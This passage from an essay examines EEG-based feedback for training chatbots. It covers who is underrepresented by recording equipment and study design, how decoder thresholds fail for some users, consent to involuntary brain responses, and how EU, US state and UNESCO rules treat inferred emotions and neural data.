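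The same gap makes it hard to assess text cues and brain signals for these users. A classifier trained mostly on people who express gratitude effusively might classify a brief, neutral "That works" as disappointment. A decoder might likewise misinterpret signals from someone whose usual responses differ from those in its training data. Neither error has been established, and RLVER and the dual-loop method provide no evidence either way because they used simulated users. A useful test would collect explicit ratings of the same replies from neurodivergent and other users, then compare the classifier's or decoder's error rates across the groups.

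### Who is lost to the equipment

EEG depends on close contact with the scalp, so some people are harder to record than others. For *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander applied gel until the electrical resistance at each electrode (its impedance) was below 20 kilohms. Thick, coarse or tightly curled hair can hold ordinary electrodes away from the skin, and some braids and extensions cover the spots where electrodes must go. If researchers respond by recruiting people who are easier to fit, they bias whose reactions they collect. They can reduce this bias with electrodes designed for more kinds of hair, but they would also have to report who they turned away.

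Participants also need stamina, since the full set of tasks in that study took about three and a half hours. Gherman and Zander selected people who rated their own English highly and held similar social views. A model trained on these participants' reactions would learn from a narrow group, even with perfect recordings.

The decoder may work badly for some people who wear the sensor. Zhang and colleagues found that the most informative electrodes differed between participants, but their system used an acceptance threshold of 0.5 for everyone. If one user's estimates tend to run 0.1 too low, a picture that should score 0.55 gets 0.45, and the system rejects it. Calibration could adjust the threshold for that user, but only if they can give enough reliable answers.

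A signal can be useful even when it is decoded poorly. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with brain signals from twelve people, one person at a time. For nearly all of them, the arm learned faster than it did without the signals, even where the decoder was only moderately accurate. It's unclear how personal the decoders were, because one passage describes training a separate decoder on each person's data and another describes training on data from the other eleven people. The task was reaching for an object, so the result provides little evidence about how people differ in their reactions to language.

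### Consent to a response you can't withhold

A person can refuse to rate an answer, or give a rating that reveals little, but it is much harder to withhold a brain response while reading with a sensor on. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* presents it as an advantage that systems using brain signals can work without the user's awareness, since this saves effort. But it is a drawback for consent, because the user can't tell when she has given feedback or what it was.

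The recording can also contain more information than the task requires. Gherman and Zander could decode both factual errors and morally charged words from EEG, so a company that collected EEG only to find its chatbot's mistakes could also learn which subjects a user finds morally important. Their method could not determine whether the user agreed with a statement, but if the company kept the raw recordings, it could try again with a better decoder.

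People seem to distinguish between giving feedback and having it inferred. *PRISM-X* participants rated six ways of personalizing a chatbot on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that used preferences they had stated or ratings they had given averaged 74.2 out of 100, while passive methods averaged 52.5. Physiological responses and psychological characteristics were the least acceptable sources. These participants had agreed to take part in AI research twice, so the wider public might be more cautious.

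Explicit feedback lets people control what they disclose, but their answers may not reflect real preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a settled opinion, or invent one on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

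Consent to a recording also doesn't settle how it may be used later. Harada and Oseki trained a language model on EEG that volunteers had provided years earlier for research on reading. Kirk, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, asked returning participants for permission to link their new answers to their old ones. People who provide brain data could be asked to consent separately to its use in the immediate reply, its use in training models for other users, and its storage for future decoders.

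Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent, strong encryption and safeguards against unauthorized decoding. Encryption protects a recording from outsiders, but not from the company that holds the key. Decoding the signal on the user's own device, sending only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and deleting the rest would protect the user better, but developers could no longer use the recording to find errors or improve the decoder.

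### The law on inferred emotions and neural data

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the ban as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from such data.

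An office chatbot that read an employee's satisfaction from EEG would therefore probably be illegal, since the Act's explanatory text lists satisfaction as an emotion. A company that fitted its paid annotators with EEG caps could also be breaking the law, although the Act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research. It is less clear whether the Act prohibits measuring mental workload or engagement, which NeuroChat measures, because the explanatory text excludes physical states such as fatigue.

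The ban does not cover inferring emotion only from the words a person writes. At work, a chatbot could classify "I still feel awful" as sadness, but inferring the same sadness from the rhythm of the person's typing would count as using biometric data. Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people exposed to it.

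Several US states specifically protect neural data, but they define it differently. Colorado's 2024 law covers it as sensitive data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so data used only to estimate satisfaction might not qualify. California's 2024 law has no such condition and covers measurements of both the central and peripheral nervous systems. It excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a brain response predicted from text alone would not count. Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025, and Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Colorado requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, whereas California mainly gives people a right to limit how companies use it.

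UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what governments write into their own laws.
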